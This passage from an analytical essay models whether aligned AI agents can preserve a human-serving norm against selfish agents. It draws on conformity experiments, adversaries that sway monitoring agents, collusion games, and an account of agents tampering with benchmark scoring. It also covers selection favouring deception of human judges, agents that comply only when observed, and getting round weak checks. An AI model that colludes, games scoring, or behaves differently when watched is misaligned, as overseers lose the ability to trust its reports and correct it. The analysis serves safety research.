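Suppose agents prefer the first opinion. There is always a stable solution in which most of them hold it. If conformity is strong enough, there is also a second stable solution in which most hold the opinion they would otherwise reject, because each sees the others holding it.

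To find where this second state disappears, treat the two sides of the equation as graphs. At the boundary, the curve on the right only just touches the straight line on the left, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(*m* + *h*)]), which at a resting point is simply β(1 − *m*²). Setting this equal to 1 gives

*m*² = 1 − 1/β

This has a solution with two separate states only if β is above 1, so weak conformity can never trap a group. Rearranging the resting condition gives *h* = artanh(*m*)/β − *m*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Inserting the negative value of *m* gives the boundary:

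|*h*| = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so |*h*| = 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. A group with a weaker preference than this has two stable states, while a group with a stronger preference always returns to the opinion it prefers.

It is easier to judge these values by asking how often an agent would pick its preferred opinion if the rest of the group were evenly split:

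| Strength of conformity (β) | Preference at the boundary (\|*h*\|) | Choice of preferred opinion in an evenly split group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

When conformity is strong, a group can stay stuck on a position that nearly every member would reject if the other members were evenly split.

Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had two stable states for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B conformed less and had fewer such pairs. To check the formula's boundary between one and two stable states, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs per model and started groups with 95 per cent of agents on the side the model disfavoured. The formula correctly predicted which groups stayed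 there and which returned to the favoured side.

Most of these pairs are contested political opinions, such as gun control against gun rights, and a few are matters of taste, such as cats or dogs. Models probably have a much stronger preference for safety norms, which developers deliberately train into them. Gemma groups always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however many agents started on the other side. If models prefer the human-preserving norm at least that strongly, conformity alone won't keep a group from returning to it. But the table shows that the preference needed for this rises with β, and larger models in the same family tended to conform more.

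### Shifts that last after the minority leaves

De Marzo and colleagues also added committed agents to groups of 50 and later removed them. Adding 35 made a Gemma group change sides on whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, and the group did not switch back after they left. Those 35 were about 41 per cent of the enlarged group, but in some cases fewer than 10 per cent were enough. With the energy pair, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect.

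The equations also show that a mild preference for the norm lowers the tipping threshold. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group picks the aligned position 60 per cent of the time. The group then settles with about 99 per cent of agents aligned if it starts above a threshold of 40 per cent, and with about 3 per cent aligned if it starts below. Aligned agents need a majority in the farming game, but the threshold is lower here because agents' own judgement favours the norm and the equations leave out what they lose by following it.

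A committed minority can still overcome this advantage. In the same example, 15 committed dissenters would be enough to tip a group of 50 if they joined it. They would make up 23 per cent of the enlarged group, less than the third that selfish agents need in the farming game if the norm takes half of output. The aligned position would also be easier to restore than in that game, because six committed aligned agents could bring the group back after the dissenters left.

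Agents respond to the balance of opinion they see, which may differ from the actual balance. A small group that posts more often than everyone else, or that controls which messages others read, can look like a majority. An aligned majority's norm could therefore be displaced by a minority that posts more often, if the majority rarely mentions the norm.

### Groups that recover

Other groups return to normal once the pressure stops. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. Agents met in random pairs and remembered their last five meetings. The prompt rewarded them for making the same choice as their partner. After 15 honest rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with adversaries that always chose to dismiss.

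Magistrali and Shani forecast the effect of each attack before running it, using only records from the honest rounds. From these they calculated *g*(*d*), how often an agent dismissed the alert when it remembered *d* dismissals among its last five partners. If honest agents dismiss with probability *m* and *k* of the twelve are adversaries, the share of dismissals that an agent sees is roughly

φ = [*k* + (12 − *k*)*m*]/12

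If we treat the five memories as independent draws, we can calculate the probability that an agent remembers each possible number of dismissals, *d*. Averaging *g*(*d*), weighted by these probabilities, gives the rate at which honest agents will dismiss next. The forecast is the value of *m* for which this next rate also equals *m*.

| Adversaries among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured dismissal rate |
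|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

Without adversaries, the rate was about 53 per cent. The forecasts are very close, though their official test was easy to pass, because a constant guess of 65 per cent would also have been within the permitted five percentage points each time. In groups of 24 and 48, the forecasts stayed within five points but were consistently too high.

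To test whether the group would recover, the researchers put six adversaries into it for either 5 or 30 rounds and then replaced them with fresh honest agents. The dismissal rate returned to about 53 per cent in both cases.

But a group can remain unsafe even after its average recovers. In another test, the researchers waited until at least three quarters of the honest agents had dismissed the alert for three rounds in a row, then removed the adversaries without replacing them. All four groups left this state within nine rounds but re-entered it around 50 rounds later. Each group had only six agents left, and the average agent still dismissed the alert about half the time, so chance alone could return a group to this state.

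### What decides between lasting capture and recovery

The strength of conformity explains much of the difference. In the honest groups that Magistrali and Shani studied, raising the share of dismissals by one percentage point made agents dismiss only about half a point more often, so the change faded. In De Marzo and colleagues' formula with β = 2, adding one point to one side of an evenly split group makes agents about two points more likely to choose that side, so the change grows until nearly everyone is on one side.

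The choice of model may account for part of this. Llama 3.1 8B, the only model in Magistrali and Shani's group experiments, was one of the less conformist models in De Marzo and colleagues' study. The fitted curve from Magistrali and Shani's experiments implies that a one-point change could move agents by at most 0.90 points. A second stable state would require more than 1 point, which the uncertainty range of 0.78 to 1.02 doesn't quite rule out. Magistrali and Shani calculate that the maximum would exceed 1 if agents' choices were less random, but they did not run groups under those conditions.

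A longer memory should make a group harder to tip, as in Centola and colleagues' model, but it could also make the adversaries' influence last longer. In the monitoring task, each agent remembered its last five meetings and had about two per round, so its memory was replaced within two or three rounds. That probably helped the groups recover quickly after honest agents replaced the adversaries. De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no memory, yet their groups could stay tipped indefinitely because every agent kept seeing the others' current opinions.

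The agents' own judgement matters most when the right answer is clear. Most of Magistrali and Shani's tests used a borderline alert, but one used an explicit rule against dismissing an alert when a required audit record is missing. Alone, the model broke this rule less than 0.2 per cent of the time. When six of the twelve agents in a group silently dismissed the alert, the honest agents broke the rule about 1 per cent of the time, no more often than in a group without adversaries. When the adversaries gave persuasive reasons, the rate rose to 5 per cent.

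Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a safety norm, and it is encouraging that the rule held with half the group against it. But a rule to provide for humans would leave more room for judgement, since agents could agree on it and still disagree about how much is enough. The rule would probably start to erode in those borderline decisions.

Letting honest agents explain themselves can make a group less responsive to attackers, but it can also move the group closer to the point of failure. On one borderline alert, three adversaries who argued their case raised the dismissal rate by 21 percentage points when honest agents couldn't see each other's reasons, and lowered it by 2 points when they could. But visible reasons had already raised dismissals from 26 to 43 per cent before the attack. On another alert, groups that saw genuine explanations reached the three-quarters mark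 an average of 39 rounds earlier than groups that saw random words.

### Copying what succeeds

In the examples so far, agents copied what others said or did without checking whether it benefited them. If agents can also see the results, rule-breaking can spread because it works. In Han and colleagues' collusion game, successful colluders increased their capital by 20 per cent, failed colluders lost 20 per cent, and everyone else's capital stayed the same. Colluding was therefore profitable on average if it succeeded more than half the time.

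When collusion required four agents to succeed, the agents trained against it initially colluded 36 per cent of the time. If they chose independently at that rate, an agent that colluded would have been joined by at least three others in about 48 per cent of rounds. The training had left colluding close to break-even, so a single visible success could easily lead more agents to collude. In one run that Han and colleagues describe, five of the eight agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. In their written reasoning in the second round, the agents cited the first round's result.

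A second experiment put agents under pressure from a majority with opposite instructions. Eight agents negotiated over a shared number. Some were told to push it up and the others to push it down, and all could see one another's proposals, scores and comments. Agents broke their instructions more often when the split was seven against one than when it was closer to even. Extra training in following the assigned role kept violations low for all six rounds, while violations increased in the same model without it, so training doesn't always wear off as quickly as it did in the collusion game.

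Passaro and colleagues recount a case outside such games, in which the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 drew one another into tampering with their benchmark's scoring.

Refusing to trade with selfish agents slows their growth. When agents copy success, it can also protect the norm because other agents see selfish agents fail instead of succeed. In the harder versions of the collusion game, early failures discouraged further attempts. An aligned majority would benefit most from making the first violations fail publicly, before a few successes persuade its own members to join in.

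## What a head start is worth

Suppose that aligned agents neither refuse to trade with selfish ones nor influence what they do. All they have is a lead. If aligned agents start with a share *x* of the total, and selfish agents grow faster by a fraction *r* per cycle, the two groups reach parity after *t* cycles, where

*t* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) / ln(1 + *r*)

| Selfish agents' growth advantage per cycle | Parity from a 90% lead | From 99% | From 99.9% |
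|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 221 cycles | 462 | 694 |
| 5% | 45 | 94 | 142 |
| 10% | 23 | 48 | 72 |

A norm that takes one eleventh of output gives selfish agents a 10 per cent growth advantage. At that rate, cutting their starting numbers to a tenth delays them by only about 24 cycles, however few there were to begin with. Halving their growth advantage roughly doubles the total time they take to catch up.

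The figures in the table also hold only if no new selfish agents appear. If one per cent of aligned agents turn selfish each cycle, and selfish agents grow 10 per cent faster, even an entirely aligned starting population reaches parity in 24 cycles. A lead alone therefore only delays parity. To make the lead permanent, aligned agents have to use it to slow the growth of selfish agents or to stop new ones from appearing.

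### When a bigger group grows faster

A group's size may itself speed up its growth. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that once AI accelerates AI research, growth could keep accelerating, so that even a small lead could soon become decisive. He is writing about countries, but the idea also applies to groups of agents.

Suppose each group's growth rate is proportional to its size. If *A* is the size of the aligned group, *B* the size of the selfish one, and *s* the fraction of output the norm takes, then d*A*/d*t* = (1 − *s*)*A*² and d*B*/d*t* = *B*². The aligned group's share keeps rising if (1 − *s*)*A* starts out larger than *B*, that is, if its share starts above 1/(2 − *s*). Norm enforcers need the same majority in the farming game, because a group's growth rate there is also proportional to its share. For a norm that takes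 an eleventh of output, the threshold is 52 per cent, so a 90 per cent majority would be safe.

This works only if each group keeps its discoveries to itself. If selfish agents can copy or steal what the majority learns, everyone speeds up together and the aligned agents still have their handicap. Growth also can't accelerate forever. Once it slows, any remaining selfish agents start to catch up again, so the majority would have to secure something more lasting before then.

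### Owning compute and energy

Scarce resources could make a head start last. If aligned agents own 90 per cent of the world's computing power and energy, nobody can take it from them and no more is available, selfish agents cannot grow beyond the remaining 10 per cent. The aligned agents can then give half of their output to humans without losing any of their share.

The value of a head start then depends on how much of the lead is left when expansion ends. A 90 per cent majority with a 10 per cent growth disadvantage still has 78 per cent after ten cycles and 57 per cent after twenty. MacAskill suggests that settling space could fix shares in this way if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so the race could be short. But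 he also notes that past periods when defenders had the advantage, such as the eras of castles and trench warfare, ended.

Renting hardware would be much worse for aligned agents than owning it. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers an economy of *emulations*, software copies of human brains that can do almost any job. In a competitive market, owners would keep making copies until an emulation earned only enough to pay for its hardware and bandwidth. A selfish agent in that market would just cover its costs, so an aligned agent that gave away a tenth of its income would have to shut down. An aligned majority that rented its hardware could therefore disappear much faster than the table suggests, but one that owned the hardware could collect the rent and pass some of it on to humans.

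### Exact copies that still drift

A majority could also try to stop its own members from turning selfish. Part of this, preventing random errors, is easy for software. If a stored bit has a one per cent chance of damage, keeping three copies and using the majority value cuts the chance of an error to about 3 in 10,000, and five copies cut it to about 1 in 100,000. Finnveden and colleagues explain that computers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each step several times and passing on the most common result. A calculation of *w* steps then takes roughly *w* log *w* steps, which is practical even when *w* is huge. The errors have to be independent, but keeping copies in many places protects against most local disasters.

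Error correction protects the stored norm from corrupted bits, but not from changes caused by learning. An agent has to learn new facts and habits to do its job. If its goals are mixed up with everything else it knows, as they seem to be in humans, learning may shift them even if the computer processes every bit correctly.

To counter drift, Finnveden and colleagues propose restoring agents to earlier versions. Suppose each agent has a one per cent chance of drifting each week. Without resets, half of all agents drift within 69 weeks. Resetting every agent to its original state every four weeks keeps the drifted share below 4 per cent, provided that drifted agents can't dodge the reset or copy themselves first.

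For jobs that need more than four weeks of experience, less experienced copies could supervise the experienced ones and block anything catastrophic. The supervisors might read a faithful summary of an experienced copy's plan and check whether the plan breaks a rule they would never want broken. For a major decision, an institution could start several fresh copies and give them the same evidence in different orders. If the order changes their verdict, something other than the evidence is affecting it.

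Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. It could forbid its agents to think about questions that kept leading them astray, or in the extreme case halt philosophical and technological progress altogether. (They also warn that resetting and testing AI systems to prevent drift could be a moral catastrophe if those systems' interests matter.) An institution without serious rivals could take these precautions. A majority in a competitive market probably couldn't, because resetting its agents would erase what they had learned while its rivals' agents kept learning.

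### Groups of copies with shared loyalties

The benefits of resets might outweigh the drawbacks, though. Shulman's paper is about *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could test one saved copy exhaustively, then use it to staff an army or bureaucracy, replacing each worker with a fresh copy before its values could change. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), Shulman extended the argument to intelligent software in general.

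The same method would make the group more productive. People work much better at some times than at others, so a group could save an emulation at its peak and start a fresh copy for every short task. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A twofold gain would offset a norm that halves output.

Selfish groups could also use this method, because it preserves whatever loyalty the saved copy has. Shulman also expects strong competition to push groups to alter emulations in ways that raise productivity but risk insanity or changed values. He therefore suggests shaping the first emulations carefully, in the hope that they will coordinate to restrain competition before it changes them. Groups that distrusted one another could send joint inspection teams, with copies from every group, and reset the inspectors regularly so that they couldn't take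 secrets back to their own groups.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the benefits of shared values outweigh the drawbacks by so much. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Hanson, 2011), he points out that copies which learn different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind, so a group that keeps resetting to a single version loses much of what its members discover. Finding and removing stray values could also take a lot of resources. Evolution and human organisations both produce strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. Hanson thinks contracts and property rights would capture most of the gains from coordination with fewer resources.

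His argument about innovation seems right for a group that has to compete. The argument about stray values is weaker here, because the members of an aligned majority have to agree on only one norm, and testing for that should take less effort than testing for complete loyalty.

### Institutions that AI systems enforce

Building on Finnveden and colleagues, MacAskill combines these pieces into an institution that requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a human can. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to make enforcing it its goal. It then gives that AGI authority over the police and the military, whose own AI systems also obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in many places. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check whether they are still faithful,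 as if the US Supreme Court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant.

Two powers could enforce a treaty this way if each could verify which constitution the other's systems were built to obey. That constitution could include almost any rule, including a requirement to leave humans alive and provide for them.

The first version needn't last forever. MacAskill imagines a government that is secure for 10 years and uses that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Its long-term survival depends heavily on whether the risk of failure falls from stage to stage. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per stage, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or a little over 10,000 years, and will eventually fail. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at every stage, the government has about an 81 per cent chance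 of never failing.

An institution like this doesn't have to compete, so it could keep a norm that slows its growth without being overtaken. Finnveden and colleagues note that a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods of keeping its agents aligned, since it could forbid anyone to run the cheaper unaligned ones. But this assumes that the institution can police its rivals, which a numerical majority doesn't guarantee.

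MacAskill also describes how the next generation of AI systems might follow the norm without enforcement, because whoever designs them can choose their preferences. But designers could pass on their mistakes in the same way. He worries that designed successors might never disagree with earlier generations, and that moral progress depends partly on such disagreement.

### What selection does to exact copies

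*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows what can happen when AI systems design their successors and no such institution exists. In the model, possible programs form an endlessly branching tree, and each program determines how likely it is to produce each possible successor. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power humans give its successors.

A program can do well today and still design poor successors, so Harris follows whole lines of descent. Let *Z*ₙ(*t*) be the quantity of descendants that one unit of program *n* would have after *t* generations if nothing held the total down. When the limit exists, the program's *lineage exponent* is

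*g*ₙ = lim *Z*ₙ(*t*)^(1/*t*) as *t* → ∞

A line's exponent is the geometric mean of its growth factors in each generation. A line that alternately doubles and halves has an exponent of 1, so a line that grows steadily by 10 per cent will outgrow it, even though the plain average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25.

A head start has no effect on the exponent. If one line begins with 99 times as much as another, that advantage averages out over a thousand generations to a factor of about 1.005 per generation (the thousandth root of 99). This factor shrinks towards 1 as the number of generations grows. When two separate lines have different exponents, the one with the higher exponent eventually takes over, whatever lead the other had.

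Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because a program might have only worse successors, and theirs might be worse still. Harris therefore adds a condition he calls *η-locking*, which requires every program to have at least a fixed chance η of producing a "locked copy" that has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. He proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, nearly the whole population ends up arbitrarily close to the highest fitness any program can reach.

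To see how the proof works, suppose the highest fitness is 2 and η is 10 per cent, and consider locked copies with a fitness above 1.9. They multiply by more than 1.9 each generation, while everything else multiplies by at most 1.9. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less can't multiply faster than that. Unlocked programs with a higher fitness have at least a tenth of their successors in the locked group, so the rest multiply by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The locked copies therefore take over the population, and the same reasoning works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2.

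**Exact copying therefore doesn't preserve the norm by itself.** Suppose the best aligned program has a fitness of 1.8 because it gives some of its output to humans, while the best selfish program has a fitness of 2. Even if both produce perfect copies forever, the aligned program falls from 99 per cent of the population to a minority after 44 generations. Copying helps the norm only if following the norm brings the most computing power.

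The value of a head start depends on what humans reward. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of a part from real capability and a part from deceiving the people who judge them. If the two evolve independently, selection maximises both. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2. Fully capable honest programs then have a fitness of 10, while equally capable but fully deceptive ones have 12. If honest programs start as 99 per cent of the population, they lose their majority after about 25 generations. Harris suggests rewarding performance on objective tests instead of human impressions. Programs could still learn to game the tests, but they would gain nothing from fooling human judges.

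The theorem concerns averages, and a few terrible programs can keep appearing even when almost the entire population is excellent. It may therefore offer little reassurance if one bad program can cause a catastrophe.

Harris's result also doesn't show that norm enforcers must lose. Each program in his model has a fixed fitness, and lines of descent don't trade, fight or form coalitions, so the model leaves out the frequency dependence that enforcement relies on. The theorem does show that aligned agents can't last just by copying themselves faithfully and leaving everyone else alone.

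### Can aligned agents copy their rivals' strategies?

A more hopeful argument is that the majority can do whatever its rivals do. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins about as much "flexible influence", meaning power and resources that a group can later use for whatever it wants. If he is right, a group with 99 per cent of the world's resources can invest and expand as a selfish group would and still have about 99 per cent at the end.

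The human-preserving norm seems to break the assumption, because aligned agents can't copy a strategy of giving humans nothing. They can come close to copying it, though, by meeting only humans' current needs and postponing the rest until growth ends. The outcome then depends on whether the norm requires a fixed share of output or a fixed amount.

A fixed share slows the aligned group in every cycle, so its lead keeps shrinking. A fixed ration takes less and less of a growing output. If invested output grows by a fraction *k* per cycle and the ration is *R*, the whole series of rations reduces the group's eventual size by as much as losing *R*(1 + *k*)/*k* at the start. Take a ration that begins at a tenth of the aligned group's output, and a group that begins with 90 per cent of the total:

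| Growth per cycle | Reduction in the aligned group's eventual size | Its eventual share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 86% |
| 20% | 60% | 78% |
| 10% | The ration uses up everything within about 25 cycles | 0% |

Fast growth therefore helps the norm, at least while the growth lasts. If the AI economy grows quickly compared with what humans need to live, the majority can feed everyone and lose only a modest part of its lead, but in a slow economy the same ration can ruin the majority. Humans on a fixed ration would get none of the new wealth at first, though, and would have to trust the agents to start sharing it later.

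Christiano makes a similar distinction. People who care less about the distant future will invest less in it, and he thinks this might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could destroy much of the future's potential value. He also argued that an obedient AI would go along with people's mistakes, which an unaligned rival would exploit. Christiano answered that an AI can act on someone's wish to stay in control and gain resources without waiting for them to choose the plan. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

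Some strategies are also useless to copy. A rival might value expansion for its own sake and burn most of each new star system to reach the next one slightly sooner. Aligned agents could match its speed only by burning the resources humans were supposed to live on. They couldn't bargain for a slowdown either, since the rival doesn't regard the waste as a loss. Strategy stealing therefore works better against rivals that want resources for some later purpose than against those that only want to grow.

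### How many dangerous variants will appear?

Rivals like that may never exist. Some people argued in 2026 that those with evolutionary worries imagine agents drawn at random from all possible designs, whereas developers try only a tiny fraction of those designs. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and developers of weaker models often borrow the leaders' methods or train directly on their models' outputs. The first AI systems to surpass humans would then probably be recognisable descendants of today's Claude or ChatGPT, and a norm would not need to survive every conceivable competitor.

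This is a good reason to expect fewer kinds of invader, but the remaining ones can still do harm. In the example at the start, where one per cent of aligned agents turned selfish each cycle, the two groups reached parity after 24 cycles. Cutting that rate a hundredfold only delays parity to 72 cycles, because the first few selfish agents still multiply. Without enforcement, a narrow range of designs therefore helps in the same limited way as a bigger lead. It helps far more when there are enforcers, who can easily deal with a few invaders at a time.

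A narrow range also means fewer independent lineages, so a single fault can affect more agents at once. The argument applies mainly to expensive training, whereas anyone can change a model's instructions cheaply. Even supporters of the argument accept that someone could recreate the evolutionary problem by releasing agents that spread their own prompts across the internet, or by giving capital to models that keep learning.

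*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last for centuries, but their values change a great deal. Software never ages, yet it "consistently rots". Hanson also sees little reason to believe that AI systems will keep their values in a separate part that learning doesn't change.

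Finnveden and colleagues' resets partly address this problem, since an institution can reload an earlier version of an AI, while a firm can't bring back its founders. But software often stops working well because the world changes around it, and an older version would be no better suited to the new conditions, even if it had the original values. A majority that relies on resets therefore has to keep teaching its restored agents about the present, and their values could drift each time it does. It could avoid this by preventing the rest of the world from changing, but that would take far more power than a head start provides.

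Hanson considers that kind of power dangerous in itself. He thinks competition might eventually make values converge anyway, but that central authorities regulating competition would make them converge much faster. Such authorities, like norm enforcers, might also freeze the wrong values.

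## What the enforcing coalition must be able to do

A majority that can't police the whole world has to rely on refusing to deal with selfish agents. Chassang assumes that enforcers recognise every selfish agent they meet and that an agent they all refuse produces nothing. Real enforcers would miss some selfish agents, and some of the agents they refused could support themselves.

### How many selfish agents enforcers must catch

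Chassang doesn't work out what happens when these assumptions fail, but his game is easy to extend. Let *d* be the chance that an aligned agent recognises and refuses a selfish partner, and let *a* be the share of normal output that a refused agent can still produce alone. In an almost entirely aligned population, a selfish agent completes a trade with probability 1 − *d* and produces *a* the rest of the time. It keeps everything, so on average it has

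(1 − *d*) + *da* = 1 − *d*(1 − *a*)

to invest. The aligned agents around it nearly always trade with one another and keep 1 − *s*. They therefore drive out a rare selfish agent only if

***d*(1 − *a*) > *s***

The left side is the output a selfish agent loses through refusals, and the right side is what an aligned agent gives up by following the norm.

| What a refused agent produces alone (*a*) | Detection rate needed if *s* = 0.1 | If *s* = 0.5 |
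|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 50% |
| A quarter of normal output | 13% | 67% |
| Half | 20% | Impossible |
| Nine tenths | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that selfish agents do at least as well as aligned ones even under perfect detection.

If the norm takes only a tenth of output and outcasts produce nothing, the coalition can enforce it by catching just one selfish agent in nine. But better detection can't make up for outcasts who hardly need partners, so self-sufficiency seems a more serious threat than poor detection. An agent might become self-sufficient by owning its chips and power supply, or by stealing computing time, which doesn't require a willing partner.

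The same extension gives the largest invasion that the aligned agents can reverse. Suppose outcasts produce nothing and selfish agents make up a share *u* of the population. A selfish agent then has 1 − *d*(1 − *u*) to invest, and an aligned agent has (1 − *s*)(1 − *du*). The aligned agents gain ground if *u* is below

(*d* − *s*)/(*d*(2 − *s*))

With *s* = 0.1, this limit is 26 per cent when enforcers catch a fifth of selfish partners, 42 per cent when they catch half, and 47 per cent, the limit from Chassang's own model, when they catch all. Moderately good detection therefore gives most of the benefit. If each side of a failed trade can produce *a* alone, *d*(1 − *a*) replaces *d* in the formula, so enforcers who catch every selfish partner but leave outcasts with half their output do exactly as well as enforcers who catch half and leave them with nothing.

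Invaders are harder to stop if they can try other partners in the same round after being refused, because they go without a trade only if every partner catches them. With *n* tries, the chance of that is *d*ⁿ, which must be above *s* if outcasts produce nothing. For a norm that takes a tenth of output, enforcers who catch 90 per cent of selfish partners can allow up to 21 tries, but enforcers who catch half can allow only three. A shared record of refusals would help a great deal, because the second partner would already know what the first one found.

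### Refusing the wrong agents

A shared record would also spread mistakes. Suppose each aligned agent has a chance *w* of taking an aligned partner for a selfish one. Either partner can spoil a trade, so a trade between two aligned agents fails with probability *f* = 1 − (1 − *w*)², which is almost twice *w* when mistakes are rare. A selfish agent accepts everyone, so only its partner can spoil the trade. If outcasts produce nothing, the aligned agents now drive out a rare invader only if

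*d* > *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*

For a norm that takes a tenth of output, the effect is:

| Aligned partners each agent wrongly refuses | Detection rate needed | Largest selfish share that aligned agents can reverse if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 42% |
| 5% | 19% | 36% |
| 10% | 27% | 29% |
| 20% | 42% | 12% |

Refusing aligned partners by mistake does the most damage when detection is weak. If enforcers catch only a fifth of selfish partners, mistakenly refusing 5 per cent of aligned ones cuts the largest invasion they can reverse from 26 per cent of the population to 4 per cent.

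Enforcers can't fix weak detection just by becoming more suspicious. An agent that refused half of its partners at random would catch half of the selfish ones, but would lose so many good trades that it would need to catch 78 per cent.

### Invaders that pass for aligned agents

The detection rate also depends on the invaders, and selection favours those that are hardest to recognise. Suppose enforcers catch an ordinary selfish agent 50 per cent of the time, but one selfish agent in a hundred is disguised, and they catch it only 5 per cent of the time. The average detection rate is still almost 50 per cent, far above the 10 per cent needed if *s* = 0.1. But the disguised agents spread as the other selfish agents die out, because they earn 0.95 while aligned agents earn 0.90. Enforcers therefore have to meet the 10 per cent threshold against the best-disguised invaders, not just on average.

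A disguise may take resources to maintain. If a perfect disguise uses up a share *k* of output, a selfish agent using it keeps 1 − *k*. This is more than an aligned agent keeps only if *k* is less than *s*, the share the norm takes. This is another reason to prefer a norm that takes little. When the norm takes a tenth of output, a disguise that takes a tenth gains a selfish agent nothing, but when the norm takes half, a selfish agent can spend almost half its output on hiding and still keep more than an aligned agent.

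The simplest disguise may be to follow the norm only when somebody is watching. If others observe a fraction *q* of an agent's dealings and it gives humans their share *s* only in those, it keeps 1 − *qs* on average. That is more than the 1 − *s* it would keep by always sharing, unless others observe everything. Agents like this would spread, and humans would end up with about a fraction *q* of what they used to receive. Random checks would work better if an agent couldn't tell them from ordinary dealings, since it would then risk exposure every time it kept everything.

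Reading an agent's rules doesn't entirely solve this problem. Chassang points out that Anthropic publishes a good deal about the constitution it gives its Claude models, but that checking whether a model applies the constitution to every important decision is harder. A thorough check might also expose a company's trade secrets.

Weak checks may even make matters worse. Chassang compares them to antibiotic doses that are too low to kill bacteria and so favour resistant strains. An agent that keeps running into weak checks can learn to get round them and pass the method on to other agents, including those from other lineages, in files, prompts or code.

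He is more hopeful about a comparison with insurgents, who hide among civilians who often know things an army cannot find out for itself. Other agents could help in the same way if developers trained them to recognise misbehaviour, keep the evidence and explain it clearly to humans or to one another. A majority would then have many observers, but only if its members looked for misbehaviour.

### Agents in teams check less

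The coalition's members may not bother to enforce its norms. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice. In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each coder.

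With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing a team on a different task.

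To find the cause, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams tested less and noticed less, and when they did notice harm they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but after adjusting for the three behaviours, the difference was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

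They then tried various ways of organising the teams. On the sepsis task, the main results were:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team (percentage points) | Share of the gain due to more testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 | 62% |

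The group chat's gain was not statistically significant. The safety lead had authority to change any agent's files. The written specification hardly affected how often agents checked, so it probably worked by making their decisions more cautious. Combining the safety lead with the specification was the most reliable arrangement in both tasks, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task. In a separate test with consulting proposals, teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored worse on ethics than a single agent, but an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's.

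Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. These results are a concern for norm enforcement, which makes every agent responsible for upholding the norm. If only a fraction *c* of aligned agents check their partners, the condition for driving out a rare invader becomes *cd*(1 − *a*) > *s*. If the norm takes a tenth of output (*s* = 0.1), checkers catch half of selfish partners (*d* = 0.5), and outcasts produce nothing (*a* = 0), more than a fifth of aligned agents must check.

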